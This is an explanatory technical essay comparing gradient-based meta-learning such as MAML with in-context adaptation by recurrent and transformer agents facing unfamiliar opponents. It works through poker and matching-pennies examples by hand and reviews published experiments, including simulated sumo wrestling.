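# Adapting to other agents at test time: gradient-based meta-learning compared with in-context adaptation

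## Meeting an unfamiliar agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and reward which actions to choose. At test time, the period after training, it may meet an opponent or partner unlike any it has practised with, and it may have very little time to adjust. The agent has two main ways to adjust quickly. It can change the numbers inside its neural network as it plays, or it can keep them fixed and base its behaviour on a record of the encounter so far.

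Poker is a small-scale example of the problem. A player has fifty hands in which to adjust to a stranger. The player knows the rules and the odds but not the stranger's habits, and the best play depends on those habits. Suppose that in the last round of betting the pot holds 100 chips and the player, with a worthless hand, can bluff by betting 50. The bluff gains 100 chips if the stranger folds and loses 50 if the stranger calls. On average, it earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 chips against someone who folds seven times in ten, loses 20 against someone who folds twice in ten, and breaks even against someone who folds one time in three.

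Fifty hands are weak evidence of which side of that line a stranger is on. If a player makes this bet ten times against someone who folds exactly half the time, each bluff is worth 25 chips. But the stranger will still fold three times or fewer in about 17 per cent of such runs, by chance alone, and a player who trusts the raw count will then give up a profitable bluff. Doing better from so few hands requires outside knowledge of what strangers are usually like.

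In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a modern agent the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. An episode is one complete play of the game, here a single hand, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it, here the chips it wins or loses. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other agent. In the bluffing example, the best response is to bluff every time against the stranger who folds seven times in ten, and never to bluff against the one who folds twice in ten.

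Agents commonly learn their policies by policy gradient. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates how to change each weight to make the actions that led to high returns more probable and the others less so. It then moves all the weights a small step in that direction. The estimate depends on which episodes are in the batch, so a bluff that succeeds by luck pushes the policy towards bluffing. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate usually needs many episodes to stabilise, and that a single step can even make the policy worse. Such errors mostly average out over the millions of steps of an ordinary training run, but they may not over fifty hands.

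### When the other agent changes

Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) note that if all the other agents' policies are stationary, those agents are effectively part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. For example, a stranger at a poker table whose fixed policy is to fold to seven bets in ten is a source of randomness, no different in principle from the deck of cards.

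If the stranger starts calling after the twentieth hand, the bluff that used to win now loses, even with the same cards and the same bet. The current state of the game is no longer enough to predict the result of an action, and an average over all past hands no longer describes how the stranger plays. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) treats this kind of change as the central difficulty of learning among other learners, one that invalidates most of the results known for a single agent. The survey sorts algorithms by how sophisticated their response is. The simplest ignore the change and treat it as noise. Others forget old evidence, prepare responses to a set of expected opponent types, or learn a model of the opponent during play. The most sophisticated algorithms reason about what the opponent believes about them.

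How hard it is to adapt to another agent depends on why that agent's behaviour changes, and four kinds of other agent recur in the experiments. In the easiest case, the stranger plays one fixed policy for all fifty hands, and the agent only has to work out which one. Early research on opponent modelling assumed a fixed opponent, according to *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey of the field.

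A switching agent moves between several fixed policies. It might play cautiously until it loses a large pot and recklessly after that. Between switches it is as predictable as a fixed agent, but its opponent has to notice each switch and then stop relying on earlier evidence. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020), which argued for considering opponents that learn continuously, noted that earlier work on switching models and on meta-learning had covered only opponents that change in distinct steps and stay fixed in between.

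Some agents improve on their own schedule. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) built such opponents for a simulated sumo wrestling game in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*. They saved copies of an opponent at successive stages of its training and brought in a later copy each round, so the opponent got stronger whatever the agent did. This makes the experiment well controlled, because every method tested faces the same sequence of opponents. The setup is also contrived, as Kim and colleagues note, because the opponent did all its learning without the agent present.

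Most people and many programs learn during an encounter. In poker, a bluff against such an opponent wins or loses chips now, and it also teaches the opponent something that will affect later hands. An agent can therefore influence how its opponent changes. An agent designed as if its opponents improve independently of its actions gives up that influence, and Kim and colleagues show that this assumption can even push its training in the wrong direction.

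### Training an agent to adapt

The agent learns "what strangers are usually like" through meta-training, which is training across many tasks or agents so that adaptation to a new one is fast. Meta-training consists of two nested loops. In the poker case, the designers might assemble a training population of ten thousand simulated players. The training program draws one of them and has the agent play fifty hands against it. The inner loop adapts the agent to this opponent during the hands. The outer loop then scores the whole encounter and adjusts whatever governs the inner loop, so that the next adaptation goes a little better. The program repeats this process with another opponent.

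Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate what the outer and inner loops each learn with a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies between tasks. Steering, braking and the course of the track are the same in every task, so the outer loop can learn them once. The inner loop then has to infer how slippery the current track is and adjust the driving.

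The designers also have to decide which hands count towards the score, and this choice shapes what the agent learns to do. If every hand counts, the agent must try to win while it learns about its opponent, but if the first twenty don't count, it can call every bet in them just to see the stranger's cards. Beck and colleagues note that leaving out early hands in this way encourages riskier exploration, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so where mistakes have real consequences.

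Meta-training can also address the moving-target problem, in which other agents change as they learn. The designers can let the training opponents learn during an encounter and reset them before the next one. Each opponent changes as it plays, but the range of learners the agent meets stays the same, so the outer loop can train the agent to handle them. Beck and colleagues think this effectively resolves the problem. That seems right within the training population, but resetting opponents doesn't give the agent experience with a stranger that learns by a rule none of them used.

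Meta-training takes far more data than ordinary training, as Beck (2025) acknowledges in *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. It also fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which can make the procedure generalise less well to others, though Beck adds that this problem shrinks as designers put more computation and data into meta-training. The 2023 survey by Beck and colleagues suggested that reliable adaptation to unseen tasks may require tens of thousands of training tasks. At the time, Meta-World, a well-known set of robot-arm benchmarks, offered at most 45 distinct ones.

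The two approaches differ in what the inner loop changes. In gradient adaptation, it changes the weights. The best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), uses the outer loop to find starting weights from which one or a few policy-gradient steps help as much as possible. At test time the agent plays some hands with those weights, takes a gradient step on the results and continues with the updated network. Because the inner loop is an ordinary learning algorithm, it can in principle keep working on tasks outside those covered in meta-training. Beck and colleagues describe it as converging to a policy that no small change would improve. However, it needs data to converge. In their example, a robot cook that learns by policy gradient may touch a hot stove several times before it stops.

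In-context adaptation does not change the weights after training. The policy is a sequence model, a network whose output depends on everything it has processed so far, and its input includes the encounter's past observations, actions and, usually, rewards. RL², an early example, uses a recurrent network that carries a memory from each hand to the next. Newer agents often use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The outer loop trains the network over whole encounters, so a fold in hand three can alter a bet in hand four without any change to the weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the hypothesis that such a network comes to implement a learning algorithm in its ordinary forward computation. A robot cook that adapts this way may learn from a single burn, but Beck and colleagues think it is unlikely to learn to use a stove if it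 never saw one in training.

Language-model agents that keep notes on their own past attempts also adapt in context. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) lists reflections, stored memories and reusable workflows among their techniques, all of which work through the model's input or an external memory, with no lasting change to the weights. Under the definition in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), the context must contain evidence that the model can use to improve its later decisions, so a long prompt alone does not count as adaptation. Models can also take in only a limited amount of history. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) presents a fixed-weight agent for exploiting varied opponents and names the length of that history as the main constraint on how well the agent can model them.

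The two approaches are not sharply distinct. CAVIA, a descendant of MAML, takes gradient steps at test time but updates only a short list of numbers that the network receives as an extra input, leaving the weights fixed. Beck and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum, from those that build a known learning algorithm into the inner loop to those that learn the whole algorithm from data. They regard the trade-off between generality and speed as a feature of existing methods and leave open whether a future method could avoid it.

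### What "reliably" can mean

A claim that one method adapts more reliably than another can mean several things, and papers do not always make clear which. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that many papers use "performance" to mean a single total on the test tasks and leave readers to work out the speed of adaptation from a graph.

Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish two kinds of speed, improvement per training update and improvement per unit of experience. An algorithm that needs a hundred updates on three hands of poker to improve is slow by the first measure but fast by the second. Hands are scarce in poker, so the useful measure is the number of episodes before the return rises.

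Final performance is the level at which an agent stops improving. An agent that improves quickly at first can still level off at a low final performance. In the sumo experiments of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, additional episodes per round barely helped the meta-learned update, whereas an agent that continued ordinary training benefited considerably from them. Comparing the two methods only after a few episodes, or only after many, would therefore have missed half of the result.

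Variance is the spread of results around the average. In the bluffing example, a player facing the same stranger and using the same method of counting folds goes wrong in about one encounter in six. A high average over a thousand encounters can hide many disasters, which matters a lot to someone who will have only one encounter.

Researchers also need to say what kind of unfamiliar agent they tested on. If the ten thousand simulated players fold between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, a new player who folds 55 per cent of the time is held-out, meaning absent from training but of a familiar type. A player who never folds is out-of-distribution, because the training population contained no players of that type. Success with held-out players is weak evidence of success with out-of-distribution ones. Prior experience can even hurt. Beck and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned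 to search for a goal along one half of a circle, which slows it down when the goal is on the other half.

Another concern is safety against an opponent who exploits the adaptation. In poker, a stranger could deliberately fold thirty small pots, wait for the player to start bluffing freely, and then call when the pot is large. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced a similar result in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each side gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They trained a sequence model against many simple opponents until it could find the best response to each within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to exploit the model's adaptation, drawing it into lopsided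 cooperation and taking the larger share of the reward.

Game theorists measure a related weakness, exploitability, as the amount an ideal opponent could win from a policy beyond the game's equilibrium value. A poker player who never adjusts can't be fooled by the trick with the thirty small pots, but also wins nothing extra from a stranger who really does fold too often.

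## Both methods worked by hand in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same time. The agent wins one point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The game is small enough that a reader can check every step of both adaptation methods with a calculator.

Each round is one episode. The opponent shows Heads with a fixed probability q, which the agent doesn't know. The agent's whole policy is a single weight, θ. It shows Heads with probability p = σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ) turns any number into a probability: a θ of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so the agent's expected payoff per round is

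V(θ) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If q is above one half, the best response is to play Heads every time, and if q is below one half, it is to play Tails every time. An agent with p = 0.5 has an average payoff of zero and can't be exploited, so p = 0.5 is the equilibrium policy.

In Population A, half of the opponents have q = 0.8 and half have q = 0.2. The best response to either type earns 0.60 a round against that type and loses 0.60 a round against the other. Every fixed policy therefore averages zero over the population, so an agent has to adapt to do better.

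### MAML: one step from a prepared start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML as a way to train a network so that it is easy to fine-tune. Its inner step is ordinary gradient ascent. The slope of the payoff with respect to θ is

g(θ) = 2(2q − 1) p(1 − p),

and the agent moves its weight by that slope times a step size α, which gives an adapted weight

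φ = θ + α g(θ).

Starting from θ = 0 against an opponent with q = 0.8, the slope is 2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.3. A step size of 1 moves the weight to 0.3, which raises p only to 0.57 and the payoff to 0.09. A step size of 10 moves the weight to 3, and the payoff becomes 0.54 out of a possible 0.60. The starting point and direction are the same in both cases, so the gap in payoff comes from the step size. Finn and colleagues allow the step size to be fixed by hand or meta-learned along with the starting weights.

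The outer objective is the payoff after the step, V(φ), averaged over the population's two opponents, q = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The payoff before the step is not included. At θ = 0 the unadapted agent earns zero against any opponent, but this is the best starting point for Population A because one step of size 10 raises its payoff to 0.54 against either opponent.

To improve the starting point, the outer loop needs the slope of that average with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this meta-gradient is the average over opponents of

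g(φ) × (1 + α h(θ)), where h(θ) = 2(2q − 1) p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

Here h is the second derivative of the payoff. The factor in brackets measures how far the adapted weight moves when the starting weight moves a little. It is needed because changing the starting weight also changes the length of the inner step.

Suppose training has reached θ = 1, a starting weight that favours Heads, with α = 10. Against q = 0.8, the adapted weight is 3.36 and the payoff is 0.56. Against q = 0.2, the adapted weight is only −1.36 and the payoff is 0.35, so the average payoff has dropped to 0.46. The factor is −0.09 for the first opponent and 2.09 for the second. It is negative for the first because raising θ would shorten the inner step by slightly more than the increase in θ. Averaging over both opponents gives a meta-gradient of −0.21, which pushes θ back towards 0. Without the factor, the result would be −0.08,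 which has the right sign but is much too small in magnitude.

In a real network the second derivative is a huge matrix. Finn and colleagues avoid writing it out by computing its product with a vector, which requires one more backward pass through the network. They also tested a version that drops the second-derivative term, which reduces computation.

A real agent doesn't know q either, so it has to estimate g from the episodes it plays with θ. The outer loop then learns from fresh episodes that the agent plays with φ, and each further inner step needs new episodes from the updated policy. Finn and colleagues point out that at test time the agent can keep applying the update for more steps than it took in training.

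### RL² and transformers: reading the history

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) replaced the gradient step with a recurrent network. At each time step, the network reads the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. In matching pennies, the action and reward are enough to work out which side the opponent showed, since an agent that showed Heads and lost must have faced Tails. The network's memory resets only when a new opponent arrives.

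Duan and colleagues argue that whenever different tasks require different strategies, the network can maximise its reward over the whole encounter only by acting on a belief about which task it faces. Population A meets this condition because its two opponents require opposite choices of heads or tails.

The researchers tested RL² on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, it collected 6.7 rewards on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a rule derived from Bayesian theory. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it collected 439, against 464 for the Gittins index and 250 for random play. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins choices, it matched the index. The network could evidently represent the better procedure, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had not found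 it. Reasoning from what an ideally trained sequence model would do may therefore overstate how well a model performs after real training.

A transformer keeps the past rounds themselves in view, where a recurrent network compresses them into a running memory. In the design that Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, describes, the network turns each past step (state, action, reward and end-of-episode flag) into a vector. From these vectors it computes a key and a value for every past step, and a query for the current one. The score s of a past step is the dot product of its key with the current query, divided by a constant. The attention weight on step i is then

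exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_t)),

and the output is the weighted average of the values. Melo treats this average as a representation of the task, on which the policy then bases its action.

Suppose the opponent has shown Heads, Heads, Tails, and the values are +1 for Heads and −1 for Tails. If all three scores are equal, each round gets a weight of one third and the output is +0.33, which favours Heads. If the scores are 0, 1 and 2, so that recent rounds count for more, the weights become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 and the output is −0.33, which favours Tails. Equal weights suit an opponent that never changes, while favouring recent rounds might suit one that has just switched. The network learns how to compute the scores during meta-training, so the weighting it learns depends on the training population.

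### Why training across opponents leads to Bayesian inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why these networks come to approximate Bayes' rule even though nobody programs it into them. Counting training encounters illustrates the idea.

A sample of 1,000 encounters from Population A would include 500 with each kind of opponent. An opponent with q = 0.8 opens with Heads, Heads, Tails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, or in about 64 of its encounters. With q = 0.2, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, or about 16 encounters. The network sees the history but not q, so it must give the same answer in all 80. Heads earns 0.6 in 64 of them and loses 0.6 in 16, an average of 0.36, so training pushes the network towards Heads.

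The ratio of 64 to 16, or 4 to 1, matches the odds that Bayes' rule gives in favour of q = 0.8. Sampling the opponents does the Bayesian calculation, so the network only has to fit the results. Ortega and colleagues call this amortised inference, because the computation is done in training and very little is needed at test time. For Population A, the odds after any history are 4 raised to the power of the number of Heads minus the number of Tails, so the network needs to store only that difference.

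Ortega and colleagues examined a small recurrent network they had trained to predict tosses of coins with unknown bias. Its memory states formed a grid closely resembling a table of the Heads and Tails counts so far. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison systematic with ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough that the optimal solution is known. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum, and their internal states mapped closely onto those of the ideal Bayesian agent. The ideal agent's states mapped less closely onto the networks' states, probably because the networks kept some irrelevant detail. For example, a network might store Heads-Tails-Heads and Tails-Heads-Heads differently, although the counts are the same.

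This account assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, that training reaches it, and that the true opponent belongs to the training population. Ortega and colleagues make the last assumption explicitly and list generalisation beyond it as an open problem. An encounter can also fall outside the training distribution by being longer than those seen in training. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every model's predictions got worse once the sequences exceeded the training length.

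More recent work confirms how much a model's performance depends on the history it can read. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights on three-armed bandits. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it reached 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is best, reached 0.61. The model's score fell to about zero when the researchers cut its input to the last 32 tokens. It did the same when the payout rates changed, on average, after every episode, because past results were then of little use.

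### The same three rounds, used in two ways

Both agents now face an opponent with q = 0.8 that opens with Heads, Heads, Tails. The ideal in-context agent computes odds of 4 to 1, shows Heads every time and earns 0.60 a round.

The MAML agent estimates its slope from the same rounds. The standard policy-gradient estimate multiplies each payoff by the slope of the log-probability of the agent's move, which at θ = 0 is +0.5 for Heads and −0.5 for Tails. If the opponent showed Heads, the product is +0.5 whichever side the agent showed, because a win with Heads gives 1 × 0.5 and a loss with Tails gives −1 × −0.5. If the opponent showed Tails, the product is always −0.5. The average over the three rounds is 0.167, so a step of size 10 raises θ from 0 to 1.67. The agent then shows Heads with probability 0.84 and earns 0.41.

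Both agents use the same evidence, the count of Heads minus Tails, but turn it into a policy differently. The in-context agent commits fully to the better answer, while the gradient agent shifts its policy by an amount that depends on the step size. Full commitment does badly when the opening rounds are misleading: an opponent with q = 0.8 shows mostly Tails in about 10 per cent of three-round openings, and the in-context agent then loses 0.60 a round until the count recovers. Averaged over all openings, the in-context agent's expected payoff in the fourth round is 0.48, against 0.42 for the gradient agent.

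Even that gap comes from the choice of step size. With a step of 8.3, the gradient agent shows Heads with exactly the posterior probability that q is 0.8, which amounts to Thompson sampling. With a very large step, it follows the majority of the coins and averages 0.48, as the in-context agent does. An outer loop that learns the step size and scores only the fourth round will therefore keep making the step larger.

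A step size tuned for one quick adjustment can make later adjustment nearly impossible. A step of size 100 after the same three rounds takes θ to 16.7, where p is so close to 1 that the payoff barely changes with θ. If the opponent then switched to q = 0.2, the agent would need more than 100,000 further exact steps of that size to return to p = 0.5.

### An opponent outside the population

Population B contains only opponents with q = 0.6 or q = 0.9. Always showing Heads is the best response to both. The test opponent has q = 0.2, which makes it out-of-distribution.

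The ideal in-context agent shows Heads and loses 0.6 a round forever. More evidence does not help, because Bayes' rule can only shift belief between possibilities in the prior. After ten rounds with two Heads and eight Tails, the odds are about 29,000 to 1 in favour of q = 0.6 over q = 0.9, so the agent is nearly certain of a value that still makes Heads more likely on the next round. A trained network may not even track the count, since the same coin is right against everybody in Population B and training on it never rewards tracking. Population B therefore lacks the condition that Duan and colleagues set for learning to adapt.

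MAML's training on Population B also favours Heads. Suppose training stops at θ = 3, and the agent then takes exact gradient steps of size 10 against the new opponent.

| Gradient steps taken | θ | Chance of Heads | MAML payoff | In-context payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 | −0.54 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.92 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.83 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.47 | +0.03 | −0.60 |
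| 4 | −3.10 | 0.04 | +0.55 | −0.60 |

The gradient agent recovers because its update depends on the payoffs it receives now, and it has no prior that rules out showing Tails. Researchers call this property consistency, meaning that the learning method reaches the optimal solution of any test task given enough data. How far this holds in larger tasks is an empirical question.

The example makes MAML look better than it would in practice, for two reasons. First, the start at θ = 3 is arbitrary, and longer training on Population B would push it higher. From θ = 10, the agent would need about 1,800 steps to reach even odds. Second, the steps in the table are exact, whereas a real agent would estimate each one from a batch of rounds and keep losing while it played them. With batches of three rounds, the estimates would be very noisy. At θ = 3 the agent rarely shows Tails, and if it does so once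 and the opponent shows Heads, a single step takes θ to about 6, where the slope is about twenty times smaller. Consistency guarantees where the agent ends up, but not that it gets there within fifty rounds.

### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

One line of research seems to undercut this contrast. If a transformer can perform gradient descent internally, with its weights fixed, in-context adaptation may share the consistency of gradient methods.

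von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked with linear regression. Each task has a hidden weight vector w, the model reads N examples of an input x with its target y = w·x, and it has to predict the target for a new input. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step on the squared error with learning rate η gives the prediction

(η/N) × the sum over examples of y_i (x_i · x_new).

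An attention layer can compute the same sum. The inputs x_i serve as keys, the targets y_i as values and the new input as the query. The layer has to be linear, meaning that it uses the raw dot products as weights, without the softmax that normally makes them sum to one.

In matching pennies, the simplest case, every input is 1 and each target is +1 for Heads or −1 for Tails. After Heads, Heads, Tails, the gradient step gives w = η/3, which is the learning rate η times the equal-weight average from the attention example. So an attention layer that averages the opponent's past moves is also taking one gradient step on a tiny internal model of the opponent.

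This construction only shows that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear layers on random regression tasks, and the trained weights nearly matched the constructed ones, up to a rescaling. Deeper models did better than as many plain gradient steps as they had layers, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that for a single linear layer on this kind of data, one gradient step is the best solution training could find.

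Other studies of linear regression complicate the claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that trained transformers resemble different classical methods depending on their depth and the noise in the data, and that large ones approach the Bayesian answer. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope and converges faster than gradient descent.

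The link to ordinary language models is weaker still. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the supporting experiments trained models on the same kind of task they were tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The constructed weights would also have to be more than 99.99 per cent zeros in places, and those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, were far denser. A gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's answers changed when the researchers shuffled the examples in its prompt. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their evidence counts against a universal claim about language models but does not undermine the results on small transformers trained for the task.

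The result closest to the setting of an adapting agent is in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026), which moves from regression to reinforcement learning. It proves that one linear attention block can carry out the updates of two standard algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic. The block reads a stretch of play and the current parameters of a small policy, then outputs improved parameters, which the agent uses to collect the next stretch. This loop can run indefinitely, so such an agent could keep learning on an unfamiliar task, much as MAML does. But Liang and Lai trained the block to copy a teacher algorithm's updates, whereas an agent is usually trained for reward against a population, with no teacher to copy. Their proof that training succeeds also covers only starting points near the solution and requires sufficiently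 varied training tasks.

The two methods still differ out-of-distribution, even if a transformer runs gradient steps internally. The number of internal steps depends on the number of layers and doesn't grow with the length of the encounter, while a MAML agent can take another step whenever it has new data. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) notes that the number of layers needed for linear regression grows in proportion to the problem's condition number, a measure of how unevenly the error curves in different directions. Training also fixes the transformer's internal learning rate. When von Oswald and colleagues enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, errors rose quickly both for their trained layer and for explicit gradient descent with a learning rate tuned on the same tasks. MAML's learned step sizes may therefore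 have the same problem.

The deeper reason is that the internal gradient steps improve a prediction, which the rest of the network still has to turn into an action. Suppose a transformer trained on Population B keeps an internal estimate of the opponent's lean, and this estimate correctly falls to −0.6 against the test opponent. Nothing in training would have taught the later layers to turn a negative estimate into Tails, because Heads was the right answer in every training encounter. MAML's gradient acts on the policy itself, so the losses change the action directly.

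Training on a wider population can fix this failure without changing the method. If q had ranged from 0 to 1, the in-context agent would have learned to follow the majority of the coins and switched to Tails within a few rounds. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how much variety a transformer needs in linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs. With up to about 64 distinct training tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. Its behaviour changed between 16,000 and 33,000 tasks, and beyond that, more training brought it closer to the best general method for tasks of that type. The new tasks were held out but came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks, so they correspond to an unseen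 q between 0.6 and 0.9 rather than to the out-of-distribution opponent with q = 0.2.

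## Simulated sumo wrestlers against improving opponents

The opponents in matching pennies kept the same habits for a whole encounter. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used their sumo wrestling game for an early comparison of gradient and in-context adaptation against opponents that keep improving. The gradient method did better when experience was scarce, but the in-context agent was weak by today's standards, and some details of the setup put that agent at a disadvantage.

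### Training on pairs of opponents

MAML scores an adapted policy against the same opponent that supplied the experience. If the opponent changes between rounds, this prepares the agent for a version it will not meet again. Al-Shedivat and colleagues instead meta-train on pairs of consecutive opponents. The agent plays the current version with its starting weights θ and takes three gradient steps on the results:

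φ₁ = θ + α₁ g_now(θ)

φ₂ = φ₁ + α₂ g_now(φ₁)

φ₃ = φ₂ + α₃ g_now(φ₂)

The outer loop then scores the adapted policy against the next version. It adjusts θ and the three step sizes to minimise the meta-loss

L(θ, α₁, α₂, α₃) = −(average over pairs of V_next(φ₃)).

Here g_now is the estimated slope of the return against the current version, and V_next is the expected return against the next one. Later papers call the method Meta-PG, short for meta-policy gradient.

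Matching pennies illustrates the effect of the new target. Suppose an opponent alternates between q = 0.8 and q = 0.2 from one round to the next. If an agent at θ = 0 takes one step of size 10 after meeting q = 0.8, it will show Heads 95 per cent of the time and lose 0.54 a round to the next version. Training on pairs would make the step size negative, because a step of −10 on the same evidence earns 0.54 a round. The method can therefore learn to anticipate a change if play against one version gives information about the next.

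The outer loop's gradient has two parts. The first makes the adapted policy's successful actions more likely. The second gives the starting policy credit for the episodes it collected, which trains its parameters θ to play in ways that produce useful evidence. In poker, for example, a player who always folds never sees the opponent's cards. Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that the original MAML derivation omitted the second part.

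Every update starts again from θ. When the researchers let each update continue from the previous round's adapted weights, meta-training was unstable and often diverged. But restarting from θ creates a difficulty at test time, because the formula calls for episodes played with θ, and an agent in the middle of a match can't keep going back to its unadapted policy to collect them. It plays with its adapted weights φ and corrects the evidence with importance weights. For a single step, the rule is

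new φ = θ + α × average over episodes of [π_θ(episode) / π_φ(episode)] × (gradient estimate from that episode),

where π_θ(episode) is the probability that a policy with weights θ would have chosen the actions in that episode. In matching pennies, suppose θ is 0 and the adapted agent shows Heads 84 per cent of the time. A round in which it showed Heads then gets a weight of about 0.6, and a round in which it showed Tails gets about 3, which makes up for how rarely the adapted agent now shows Tails.

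The ratios for single actions multiply over an episode, and a sumo episode has 500 time steps. A ratio of 1.01 at every step would compound to about 145, so a few episodes can dominate the average. The agent stores up to 75 past episodes and reuses them in its updates to make the estimate more stable.

### The wrestling matches

Each wrestler is a simulated robot with four legs (Ant), six (Bug) or eight (Spider). A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. It senses its own joints, the opponent's position and the forces from contact, but not the opponent's limbs. Bug originally won 90 per cent of its games against Spider, so the researchers made the weaker bodies heavier until every pairing was roughly even.

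The researchers produced opponents by training robots against copies of themselves (self-play) and saving the policy after every training iteration. The agents under test practised against saved versions from one pool of opponents, then faced three held-out opponents, one of each body type. The held-out opponents had the same kinds of bodies as the practice pool and were trained in the same way.

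A match, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues call an iterated adaptation game, lasted 100 rounds of three episodes each. Both sides had trained for 700 iterations before the match, and the agent faced a later version of its opponent in every round. The opponent trained through 90 episodes of self-play between versions, thirty times as many as the agent had to adapt to each one.

The researchers compared four strategies. Some agents did not adapt. Others used RL², which carries a recurrent memory across episodes. "Tracking" agents kept training during the match with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard policy-gradient algorithm that had trained them. The rest used the three meta-learned steps. The recurrent agents all had the same small network, an LSTM (a common recurrent design) with 64 units. The researchers also tested memoryless networks.

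An agent gained 2,000 points for a win and lost 2,000 for a defeat, and both agents lost 1,000 for a draw. Because these outcomes are rare within 500 time steps, the researchers added shaped rewards, smaller rewards for intermediate progress such as moving towards the opponent or hitting it. The agents still received these during the test matches.

### Results with three episodes per round

In most pairings, the agents with meta-learned steps raised their win rates within about 100 episodes, even though the opponent was also improving. With the other strategies, win rates often fell as the match went on. The table shows win rates over the last 25 rounds for agents with recurrent networks, averaged over the three opponents.

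| Agent's body | RL² | Tracking | Meta-learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Bug | 36% | 30% | 45% |
| Spider | 38% | 45% | 47% |

The advantage is large for Ant and almost disappears for Spider, where tracking comes within about two points. In all nine combinations of body and opponent, the 95 per cent interval for the meta-learned steps overlaps that of the closest rival, so the result of any single pairing is uncertain. But the meta-learned steps had the highest win rate in eight of the nine, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents using them won more than half of their games in only one pairing, Bug against Spider, but because games can be drawn, a lower win rate doesn't necessarily mean they lost more games than they won.

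A second experiment, without opponents, gave a similar result. The researchers gradually paralysed two legs of a six-legged robot over seven episodes, and kept three of the 15 possible pairs of legs for testing. In the first episode, the meta-learned starting policy walked worse than the others, as expected, since it was trained only for performance after adaptation. It caught up within one or two episodes and was well ahead by the sixth and seventh. Tracking never did better than the agent that didn't adapt, and sometimes did worse.

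### When the agent gets more episodes

The ranking changes when the agent gets plenty of experience. Al-Shedivat and colleagues repeated the wrestling matches with between 3 and 90 episodes per round. Above about 50, the tracking agent learned to compete with the new opponents. At that point it was getting more than half as much practice per round as the opponent, and was in effect doing ordinary training during the match. The win rate with meta-learned steps stayed nearly flat over the whole range.

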